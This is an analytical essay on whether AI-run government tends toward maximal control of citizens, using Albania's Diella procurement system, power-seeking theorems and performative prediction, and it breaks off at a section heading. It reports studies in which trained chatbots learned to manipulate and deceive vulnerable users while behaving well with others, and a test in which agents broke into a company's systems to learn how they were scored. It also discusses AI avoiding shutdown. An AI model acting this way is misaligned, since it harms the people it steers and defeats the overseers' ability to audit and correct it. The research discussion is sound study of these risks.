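# Whether government by AI tends towards maximum control, and what that means for citizen resistance

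## What is meant by algorithmic governance, control and resistance

Algorithmic governance is the use of software, including AI, to make or carry out government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, which firm wins a contract or whose tax return an inspector opens. As AI systems take on more of this work, writers have come to disagree about how they affect the power of the state. Some hold that a state run largely by AI would drift towards ever tighter control of its citizens, whoever was in charge. Others answer that the outcome depends on who governs and how the systems work, or that AI provides less control than expected. The dispute bears on when citizens may resist their government, an old question in political philosophy, and on whether resistance would still achieve anything.

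A much-discussed case is Albania's plan to let an AI system award public contracts. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the state's online services portal, as a member of his cabinet. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes him as saying that Diella would help make public tenders "100% incorruptible". According to Tirfax News, he expected AI to run 95% of the procurement process, using a system developed with Microsoft that would be fully operational by the end of 2026.

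The government is set to miss that date. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella decided anything, and four months later *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still described it as a chatbot. At a press conference in 2026, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had not objected to them and that building could start, according to the Albanian Government's transcript. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that in November he presented a new model of centralised procurement and announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would soon join Diella. Diella's avatar promoted the model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported Rama as saying that work on the system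 itself was only then beginning. In an undated statement in Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of "next year". She probably means 2027.

Under the plan, Diella would gather data on every bidder from more than 40 public registries, draft the technical specifications, calculate the ceiling price and evaluate the offers. But in a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of Albanian public procurement, also on the Albanian Government's website, Rama said that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", and that anyone could retrace each step by hand.

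*The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, by the University of Virginia law professor Michael Livermore in The Regulatory Review, gives one reason why a measure against bribery raises a question about power. Livermore grants that Albania may be a defensible case because its corruption problem is real. But local officials also use public contracts to respond to pressure from their communities and to build alliances that may one day challenge the governing coalition. An algorithm that eliminates favouritism may eliminate these uses too, and a coalition that sets the scoring rules also sets them for its opponents.

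Thousands of people across the Albanian state used to handle tenders. The government has now moved all ministry tenders to one body, the Central Purchasing Operator, and Rama is encouraging local authorities to follow, as Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Rama* for the public broadcaster RTSH on 17 November. Whoever writes the specifications and maintains the software will hold much of the discretion those officials had. The decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama personally responsible for Diella, the "virtual minister". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. At the time of that report, in August, nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among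 the suspect tenders, so the case proves nothing about the system. It does suggest that bribes would go to the people behind the system once bribing evaluators no longer worked.

Albania's case is limited evidence about the effects of AI because a good part of this concentration does not require it. A government could have moved all its purchasing into a single office using paper files.

### A scale of delegation

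"Government by AI" can mean a chatbot that finds the right form or a machine that makes laws. The scale below sorts the cases by how much the people in government still do.

| Step | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Drafts, summarises, ranks or flags | Make the decision | A summary of parliamentary papers for a civil servant |
| Sign-off | Produces a decision | Approve or reject it | Albania's planned evaluation of bids |
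| Execution | Decides and enforces | Set the rules and hear complaints afterwards | A system that calculates a debt and deducts it from a benefit |
| Policy | Sets the rules | Choose broad aims, at most | A system that designs and revises the tax code |

*Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a discussion paper from the New Zealand think tank Maxim Institute, draws a similar line between government "with" algorithms, where AI supports people who decide, and government "by" algorithms, where AI allocates and prioritises while people supervise. Henderson and Scrimgeour worry that a state can cross this line without noticing. People tend to defer to automated advice even when there are signs that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, and a hurried official may approve whatever appears on the screen. Human sign-off therefore covers both a commission that reads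 the bids for itself and one that approves two hundred awards in a morning. One way to tell them apart is to check how often each overturns the system's output, and Henderson and Scrimgeour recommend audits of such overrides.

Most governments are still near the top of the table. Henderson and Scrimgeour cite an EU analysis of 250 cases, in which public bodies used AI mainly to improve services, then for internal management, and relatively rarely to help with policy decisions. They also reviewed official material from several governments. Canada's public register lists more than 400 systems across 42 federal institutions, some still at the research stage. Britain planned to give civil servants licences for commercial assistants such as Gemini and Claude in early 2026. Australian agencies use AI to transcribe archives and summarise parliamentary documents, and Singapore says publicly that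 AI should be a "co-pilot, not an autopilot". Execution without a human decision in each case dates back at least to the welfare scandals of the 2010s, when automated systems raised false debts against claimants.

The United Arab Emirates has announced a much bolder plan. According to the Dubai Media Office, it aims to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), an official notice of 12 May, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Computer Weekly quoted Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, as saying that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". But the programme that federal officials launched in August runs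 under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to a company blog post, Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026). These descriptions belong to different rows of the table, and the 50% target does not specify how many of the finished systems will wait for a person's approval.

None of these governments has announced an AI system that sets policy, and some of the most striking claims in the debate concern only such systems. The main one rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference. The thesis has little bearing on a government unless an AI system within it has wide freedom to choose its means, and a program that scores bids for road repairs has very little such freedom. The fear that officials will no longer be able to object requires much less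 delegation to AI. It applies from the sign-off step onwards, as soon as approval becomes a formality. Livermore marks this change by using "algocracy" for algorithms that support human institutions and "algoarchy" for algorithms that have replaced the people in them who could object.

### Three things called control

Control here means a government's ability to know, predict and determine what its citizens do. (AI researchers also use the word to mean keeping an AI system within bounds, which is a separate subject.) People who warn of control may mean any of these three abilities, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

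The most obvious one is knowledge. The Albanian system would keep a virtual file on each business to spare firms their paperwork. A patient clerk with access to every registry could compile the same file for a handful of firms, but the software would compile it for all of them as a by-product of filling in forms.

A government can also shape conduct. It can do so crudely, by deducting a fine before anyone has contested it, or it can try to change what people want. Henderson and Scrimgeour take an example of the second approach from Mökander and Schroeder, who imagine an AI system that optimises tax policy through repeated large-scale experiments. Over enough rounds, the experiments might change citizens' preferences until they suited the policy. The government would then have treated its citizens as experimental subjects without forbidding anything. Mökander and Schroeder also see an advantage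 in such a system because its designers would have to state the policy's aims explicitly, and the public could then argue about them.

The last ability is to remove people's means of objecting. Livermore writes that in automated systems "there is no one to persuade". Rama's reply, in effect, is the manual audit, which partly answers him. But a losing bidder can only learn from an audit what happened. To change the result, the bidder also needs a commission or court that can overturn the award and sometimes does.

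These abilities do not always go together. If Albania builds what Rama describes, the state will know a great deal about each firm, but firms will still have their ways of objecting. A benefits office may know almost nothing about its claimants, yet answer them only through a web form with no way to appeal. I suspect most people would rather deal with the Albanian system, which suggests that the amount of data a state holds is a poor measure of how much it controls people.

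### Two readings of holder-independence

Control maximisation is a tendency to increase a government's abilities to control its citizens beyond what its stated purposes need. The boldest claim in the debate is that this tendency is holder-independent, meaning that it appears whatever the aims and character of the people in power. This can mean that any government that adopts AI systems gains the ability to control its citizens (the capacity reading), or that any such government will use that ability (the use reading).

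The capacity reading can be true while the use reading is false. Suppose a procurement system with a file on every firm passes from a scrupulous government to a vindictive one. The scrupulous government uses the files only to fill in bids. The vindictive one uses the same software to pick out firms whose owners fund the opposition, then searches their tax and licence records for a reason to exclude them. Both governments had this capacity from their first day in office, but only the second used it.

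A defender of the use reading might argue that even if not every government abuses the files, some government eventually will. This may well be the most plausible position, but it gives up the claim that the holder's character makes no difference. If each new government had an independent one-in-ten chance of abusing the files, the chance that at least one of ten governments would do so is about 65%. But the one-in-ten chance depends on the governments and the checks on them, and halving it lowers the result to about 40%.

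The capacity reading is not true by definition either. A system could get a yes-or-no answer about each bidder from the tax registry, store nothing, and award the same contracts while retaining far less knowledge. Where the capacity reading does hold, though, it may be grounds for complaint. Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination requires that nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. By that standard, firms under the scrupulous government already have a grievance, unless something other than its scruples restrains it.

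### The range of resistance

Resistance ranges from lawsuits to uprisings. Legal challenges use the state's own procedures. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the Albanian government used for Diella, has sued it for €1 million. Shehu reports that she also asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. Such challenges can seriously obstruct people in power. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect kidnappers threatened a technology entrepreneur with death in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

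Non-cooperation means withholding the help that a government depends on, and much of it is legal. Firms can decline to bid for government contracts, and citizens can avoid using a government portal or give it no more data than the law requires. Defection means soldiers, police or officials refusing to keep serving a government.

Civil disobedience is public, conscientious and usually nonviolent lawbreaking that aims to change a law or policy. Protesters who block the door of a government data centre and wait for the police to arrive are an example. Uncivil disobedience lacks one or more of those features. People may act in secret, evade punishment or destroy property. An example is someone who secretly corrupts the registries that supply a system's data. Revolution aims to replace the government or the constitution, whereas the other forms may leave both in place.

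A government's three abilities do not threaten all these forms of resistance equally. Detailed knowledge of citizens is most dangerous to resistance that relies on secrecy, while a lawsuit can proceed under any amount of surveillance if a court will still hear it.

### Five views

On the first view, optimisation itself leads to control, because control over people is useful to a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough. A second, more economic view is that a state run on AI resembles a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, and that a government with no need of its citizens' work will have little reason to respect them. Livermore and others argue that automation removes the friction created by human officials, who can stall or refuse. A fourth view, opposed to these three, is that the outcome depends on who governs and how the systems are built, so the same technology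 can serve a free society or a police state. The last view is that AI predicts and steers people less well than both its promoters and its critics assume.

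## The view that optimisation itself leads to control

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of reducing benefit fraud and lets it choose the methods. The system will catch more fraud if it can read every claimant's bank account, and it can plan inspections better if claimants behave the same way from month to month. It will do worse whenever a court suspends one of its checks or a group of claimants stops handing over data. A system charged with reducing burglary or measles would have similar incentives. On this view, each system would end up pursuing control even if it didn't value obedience for its own sake, whether the government that deployed it was kind or cruel.

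AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mostly criticises this kind of reasoning, but it states the core argument fairly. An agent that always does whatever maximises some fixed measure of success has "reason to control anything which gives you any leverage" over the result. This argument fits public goals better than the examples philosophers usually choose, such as a machine built to calculate digits of π, which could ignore people for a long time. Fraud, burglary and infection happen between people, so a system built to reduce them would have reason to control people.

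A political version of the argument grew out of behavioural policy. Tribune's *How Government Is Turning into Algoracy*, a 2020 opinion piece, discusses law professor Karen Yeung's work on "hypernudging", in which a government uses large amounts of data to adjust the choices each citizen faces. According to the piece, nudges narrow what people are likely to do, which makes people easier to predict and should then allow better nudges. The piece does not measure this loop, but computer scientists had begun to describe it in equations that same year.

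### From Omohundro to a theorem

The general argument dates back to 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that advanced AI systems would try to survive, improve themselves and acquire resources whatever their purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form in 2012. He listed five things that intelligent agents would probably pursue because they help with so many goals: self-preservation, keeping their present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also held that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so people can't assume that an intelligent machine will be benevolent.

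Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes self-preservation, preserving current aims and acquiring resources, but not control over citizens. Control would have to follow from these goals, because citizens can switch a system off or rewrite its aims, and they hold resources it could use.

After Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal arguments, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offered a proof. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which model a world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

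They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. E is the average over the reward functions R that the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot change where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

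Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state for ever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With nine states to choose from, its POWER is 9/10. Having more options therefore raises the reward an agent can expect, averaged over the goals it might have.

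These averages depend on which reward functions one thinks likely. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with an argument from symmetry. If an agent can end up in one of three states, "off", A or B, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possible orders. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four. Swapping the rewards of "off" and A turns any order that favours "off" into one that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the possible reward functions, which the smaller set of options can never win. With 999 ways of staying on, "off" would get the highest reward in only one in every thousand orders.

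They prove that this holds whenever one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another. So for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run, avoiding shutdown is the better strategy under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. In this model, a court order suspending a government's fraud system would count as a shutdown, and so would a successful strike by the people who maintain it.

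The proof rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the agent's policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues admit that trained systems in complicated environments rarely have optimal policies. The options must also have the right symmetry. In the claim about "most" rewards, every reshuffling of the rewards counts equally, although designers try to choose good rewards and some reshufflings are far likelier than others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, later dropped the requirement of optimality. Its result covers decision-makers from optimal to random, as long as a change of goal can redirect what the agent does.

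The biggest gap in applying the theorem to governments is that it is about one agent and its options. It doesn't show that an agent that keeps its own options open will restrict everyone else's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

### Learning behaviour and steering it

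Research on prediction offers a simpler argument that optimisation leads to control, one that doesn't assume a drive to survive. Some predictions change the behaviour they predict, which computer scientists call performative prediction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread. The forecast may prompt drastic public health measures, then look wrong because the measures worked. Other forecasts fulfil themselves, as when a rumour of a petrol shortage causes one by sending drivers to the pumps.

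In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the mathematics. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model and ℓ for its loss, a measure of how wrong it is. D(θ) is the distribution of the data z that people produce once the model is in use. The model's expected loss on those data is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings affect both the forecast and the population being forecast, because the forecast helps to shape that population. The risk, meaning the forecast's expected error, can therefore fall because the forecast fits people better or because people change to match it.

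Perdomo and colleagues define one solution for each case. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data that it has itself brought about:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all:

θₒ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In the first formula, the population stays fixed while the settings vary, and in the second, the population changes with them. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight, while optimality requires a comparison with data that would have existed under a different model. Stability amounts to learning how people behave, whereas optimality allows steering them.

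Suppose a tax office uses a system to forecast whether each citizen will file a return on time, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, and people comply with probability 0.6. The best single forecast is 0.6, which has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the system can raise compliance to 0.95 and forecasts 0.95, the error falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth of what it was, even though nobody asked the system to raise compliance.

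Pushing compliance down to 0.05 would also give an error of 0.0475. The score improves as behaviour becomes more uniform, whether people uniformly obey or uniformly refuse. A forecaster of this kind would therefore be poorly suited to a tyrant who wants obedience.

The system could also improve by learning more. Suppose half the population files on time with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, and the office obtains data that let it distinguish the two groups. Average compliance is still 0.6, but the error drops to 0.15 even though nobody's behaviour has changed. This is the first kind of control, knowledge. Once no further data would help, the remaining error can fall only if people change.

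A forecast can be used to steer people's behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same reasoning applies to the tax office. Suppose the office publishes its compliance forecast, and each percentage point above 50 raises compliance by a quarter of a point from a starting level of 60%. A system that only learns will settle on a forecast of about 63.3%, which matches the actual compliance rate and gives an average squared error of about 0.232. A system that minimises performative risk will publish 70%. Only 65% of people then comply, so the forecast is five points too high, but the average squared error falls to 0.230. The system has accepted a less accurate forecast to make people slightly more predictable. The gain is tiny here because the forecast has little effect on anyone.

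How much effect a system could have is what Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner set out to measure in *Performative Power* (2022). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists their measure among the concepts related to performative prediction. For a population U and a set F of things the system might do, it is:

P = the maximum over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

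Here z(u) is the current data about person u, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the system did f, and the sum runs over everyone in U. Performative power is the largest average change the system could cause. If the tax office's strongest measure makes 35 in every hundred citizens file on time instead of late and affects nobody else, its performative power over filing is 0.35. Hardt and colleagues had digital platforms in mind. They show that a firm with little performative power can do no better than fit its model to current data, while a firm with a lot of it can gain by steering people's behaviour. A state can fine people, set their deadlines and withhold their benefits, and few of them can move to another country.

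### What has to be true before a system steers

The system in the example will shift the compliance rate only if four conditions hold. It needs a means of influence, such as choosing whom to remind or inspect. Its training must reward it for results measured after that influence has taken effect, because a model fitted once to last year's returns gains nothing from changing this year's. The training process must also identify which measures lower the error, either by trial and error or from a model of how citizens respond. Finally, nothing else in the system's objective or permissions can forbid this influence or penalise it enough to outweigh the benefit.

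Routine retraining usually fails the second condition, because each new version of the model fits the latest data and treats the population as given. Retraining can even leave the forecaster worse off. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for a stable model end up at the settings with the highest performative risk. So repeated prediction doesn't necessarily lead to control, even when the predictions affect the population.

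However, governments rarely want forecasts for their own sake. A fraud office wants less fraud, and will judge its system by whether fraud falls. *When Predictions Shape Reality* similarly distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence people, and gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it. A system judged on outcomes is meant to influence people from the start, though how far it will go and by what means remains an open question.

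### Experiments with trained systems

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether training produces this kind of steering when nobody has asked for it. They built a small simulation of content recommendation, in which the items shown changed users' interests and affected which users stayed. The basic learner was trained only to do well on its current task, so it gained nothing from shaping future users. The researchers then added an outer loop that compared several copies of the learner over longer periods and kept the more successful ones. With a strong outer loop, the systems improved their performance partly by changing who their users were and what those users liked. In their tests, the researchers could counter this by moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy benefited from the users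 it had shaped.

The outer loop matters for government because public bodies already do something similar. An agency runs such a loop by hand when it tries three fraud systems in three regions and keeps the one with the best figures. If a system has the best figures because it has frightened people out of claiming, the agency will keep it without knowing the cause.

Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied preference change more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender optimised for long-term engagement can increase it by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues used records of past interactions to train a model of how preferences change, then used the model to estimate how a new recommender would affect users' preferences before it was deployed. Their benchmark was how preferences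 would drift without interference from the system. In their simulations, recommenders that had to stay close to this benchmark avoided manipulation and still produced engagement.

Language models can learn to manipulate too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with the rest. At that rate, an auditor who read fifty randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of missing the vulnerable users. Extra safety training and automated filters helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

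These three experiments all used simulated people, whose openness to influence was part of the design. They are good evidence that training will produce systems that steer people when steering works and the training process rewards it, but not of how strongly real citizens would respond. Agents may also look for access that their task did not grant. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the scoring worked.

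### Useful is not the same as pursued

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that power would help with many goals and that agents with those goals will probably pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with most of what he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, a fraud-detection system with access to everyone's bank records might leave them alone if its objective gave weight to privacy.

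Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, which would require them to pursue power to an extreme degree. A state can tighten its control a great deal without its AI systems pursuing power to that degree, so his point about degree has less force against the view discussed here. His point about competing values still applies, but only if someone has put those values into the system. If an agency sets a single target and rewards nothing else, its system is closer to the bank robber.

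In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what Sia would rationally choose. Sia is equally likely to choose either of two options, but some biases appear when there are three or more.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three acts, and 33% and 29% chances of choosing the other two. Sia will also tend to keep its present desires and to favour choices that lead to further choices. If it can take a prize today or wait for another tomorrow, and this choice repeats for many days, it will very probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin with waiting.

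Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. Even the bias towards having further choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that leaves it no further choices, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias favours roulette because roulette can lead to another choice.

The bias towards leaving less to chance favours acts whose results the agent can foresee. Of these biases, it looks most like a preference for predictable citizens, but the results of a crackdown depend on how people react. Gallow makes this point about a plan to eliminate humanity, which might be less predictable than the alternatives because humans would respond. Similarly, a fraud system that cut off every suspicious claimant at once could provoke lawsuits, protests and perhaps a change of government, so keeping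 the existing rules might leave less to chance.

One reply to Gallow is that Sia can have even odds of favouring any two complete plans and still tend strongly towards a particular first step. Suppose Sia is equally likely to favour each of a hundred plans, and ninety of them begin by getting access to the tax registry. Sia will then probably start with the registry. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow agreed that there are more plans of this kind, but said that they also leave more to chance and that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

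Gallow's method also assumes that nobody has chosen the agent's desires. That may be reasonable for an alien superintelligence, but a ministry would choose the target for a government system. It would probably choose one that depends on what citizens do, which would make control more useful to the system than to a random agent. It might also set limits that make control harder to pursue. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if they want anything. His second bias is also open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

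### Whether counting goals shows anything

Thorstad also objects to how the power-seeking theorems count states. Turner and colleagues' model treats being off as a single state, which is why most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad proposes replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then they would also have to accept that there is an easy way to make AI systems safe. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do, and the original result about shutdown is unsupported too.

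He finds a similar problem in the reshuffled rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would describe a robber, but that doesn't show that the person nearly became one, because upbringing and moral learning do not assign values at random, and neither does training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to find any that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

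Turner has since become much more doubtful. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he wrote that research on AI alignment rests in part on "fundamentally confused ideas". One of his complaints, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that people expect a trained system to pursue reward itself. Reward is a signal that training uses to adjust a system's behaviour, and the finished system may have quite different aims or none. A tax office system trained to have a low forecasting error will therefore not necessarily look for every way to lower it. It will steer people if steering reduced its error during training and the training reinforced it. This risk is narrower than the theorem suggests, but it is what happened with the chatbots in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

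In a later essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner argues that the danger doesn't lie in the task itself, because which plan an agent picks depends on how it makes decisions. The world determines only which plans would work and how much success the agent must give up to stay within safe ones. If an AI system could cut fraud by 35% with access to everyone's bank account and by 30% without it, those figures would be facts about the world. Whether the system accepted the smaller reduction would depend on its design.

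A comment under the essay makes the best case for counting. It describes two equal containers of gas with a sliding door between them. Closing the door will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A very clever device could beat the odds by moving the door at the right moments, but the count is still a good first explanation. The commenter leaves open whether AI plans are like gas particles, and the theorems don't settle the question.

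### Systems that are not simple maximisers

The argument is strongest for a system that maximises one quantity, and today's language models are hard to describe that way. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, although the instruction had mentioned none. Thorstad concludes that systems which understand human values this well are less likely to take a badly worded target literally.

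A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it will behave after months of training on a real target. The chatbots that learned to manipulate 2% of their users were also language models, and they behaved properly with the rest. A model that understands what people value can also use that understanding to steer them.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described the idea that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal as a hidden assumption. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to him on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea a carefully argued conclusion. It argues that an objective may contain many terms, but if most of them reach a point where more adds almost nothing, a powerful agent will put nearly all its resources into the term that is slowest to reach that point. For example, a ministry might ask an AI system for less fraud, fast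 payments and polite letters. Once payments are fast and letters polite, the system would put nearly all further effort into reducing fraud. But this argument assumes that the system maximises the whole objective, and AI Impacts doubts that the goal-directedness that makes AI commercially useful is the kind that leads to a drive to control everything.

Designers can also limit the goal. A ministry could tell the system to bring fraud below 2% of payments and then stop. The system would then have no reason to chase the last few cases, which would probably require the most intrusive measures. But Turner notes that agents which settle for a good enough result can also meet the conditions of his theorems. If most of the plans that get fraud below 2% include reading bank accounts, a system that picks any adequate plan will probably pick one of those.

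Another option is to penalise influence itself. The benchmark that Carroll and colleagues used is a penalty of this kind, and Turner (2022) developed a general way to measure an agent's side effects on the world. In the compliance example, moving compliance from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers the error by 0.1925. If the system were penalised 0.01 for every percentage point by which it shifted behaviour, the penalty would total 0.35. That is more than the reduction in error, so the system would score better by leaving people alone. At 0.005 a point, the penalty would total only 0.175, and shifting behaviour would again improve the score.

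Somebody has to choose that number. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said he expected people to turn the "knob" too far. A tax office can hardly avoid influencing taxpayers, so the penalty in its system would have to separate proper influence from improper. A minister under pressure over fraud figures would have a reason to loosen that penalty. Optimisation can therefore push a system towards control under any government, but how far it does so depends partly on choices that the people in power make and can reverse.

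## The view that a state which no longer needs its citizens will control them

AI could also lead to tighter control even if no AI system sought it. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and people have influence over governments partly because they could refuse. If AI took over most of this work, rulers would lose a reason to treat their citizens well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many small decisions that each seem sensible, without a plot by machines or politicians.

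### What governments get from people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. People do this deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also without intending to, because institutions can't run without human labour and thought. A government that wants a productive economy builds schools to get skilled workers. It relies on most taxpayers to pay willingly because it couldn't force everyone to pay. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to make governments responsive, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

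The dependence on taxes is the easiest to put into figures. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, 1 − α is the workers' share, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. Kulveit and colleagues put the workers' share in the United States at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. If we set ε to 1 for illustration, the government can raise at most 37.5% of GDP from labour. If the workers' share fell to 10%, the limit would be about 9%. A government that spends a third of GDP would then have to get most of its money elsewhere, probably from the companies that own or use AI.

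AI could also weaken the other ties between a state and its citizens. Police officers and soldiers come from the population they police, so a government that harms that population risks losing their loyalty. That risk would be smaller if surveillance software and autonomous weapons let the government manage with far fewer police and soldiers. Laws could also become harder to use. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, people might need an AI system to find out what their rights were.

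### From competition to a self-serving state

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the pressure on governments to adopt AI. Governments fear that rivals will overtake them in defence or economic planning. AI systems also work faster than officials and, in the long run, more cheaply. If a government can control them, they do not take bribes, build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. The lack of conscientious objection will appeal to a ruler who wants obedience, but the other reasons apply just as much to a well-meaning government, so the argument doesn't depend on bad rulers, at least at this stage.

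They call the next stage relative disempowerment. Life might get better in many ways, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards would need more AI to check the answers. Citizens would find it harder to criticise decisions they couldn't follow. Because the state would depend less on their cooperation, it would lose less by ignoring them or withdrawing their civil liberties.

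In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as threats or inconveniences. It sees human judgement as a source of error and delay and removes it from government, possibly as explicit policy.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Losing a reason to serve people does not give a government a reason to control them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states have always tried to preserve themselves, and that their dependence on people limited how far they went. This explains why a government that feels threatened would become harsher, but not why one that needed nothing from its citizens and had nothing to fear from them would bother to watch them.

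The pressure to adopt AI is also uneven. Kulveit and colleagues say that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for companies, which can go bankrupt, but states that fall behind seldom disappear. A small country at peace can therefore keep human officials more easily than a firm can keep human accountants.

### The intelligence curse and the palace household

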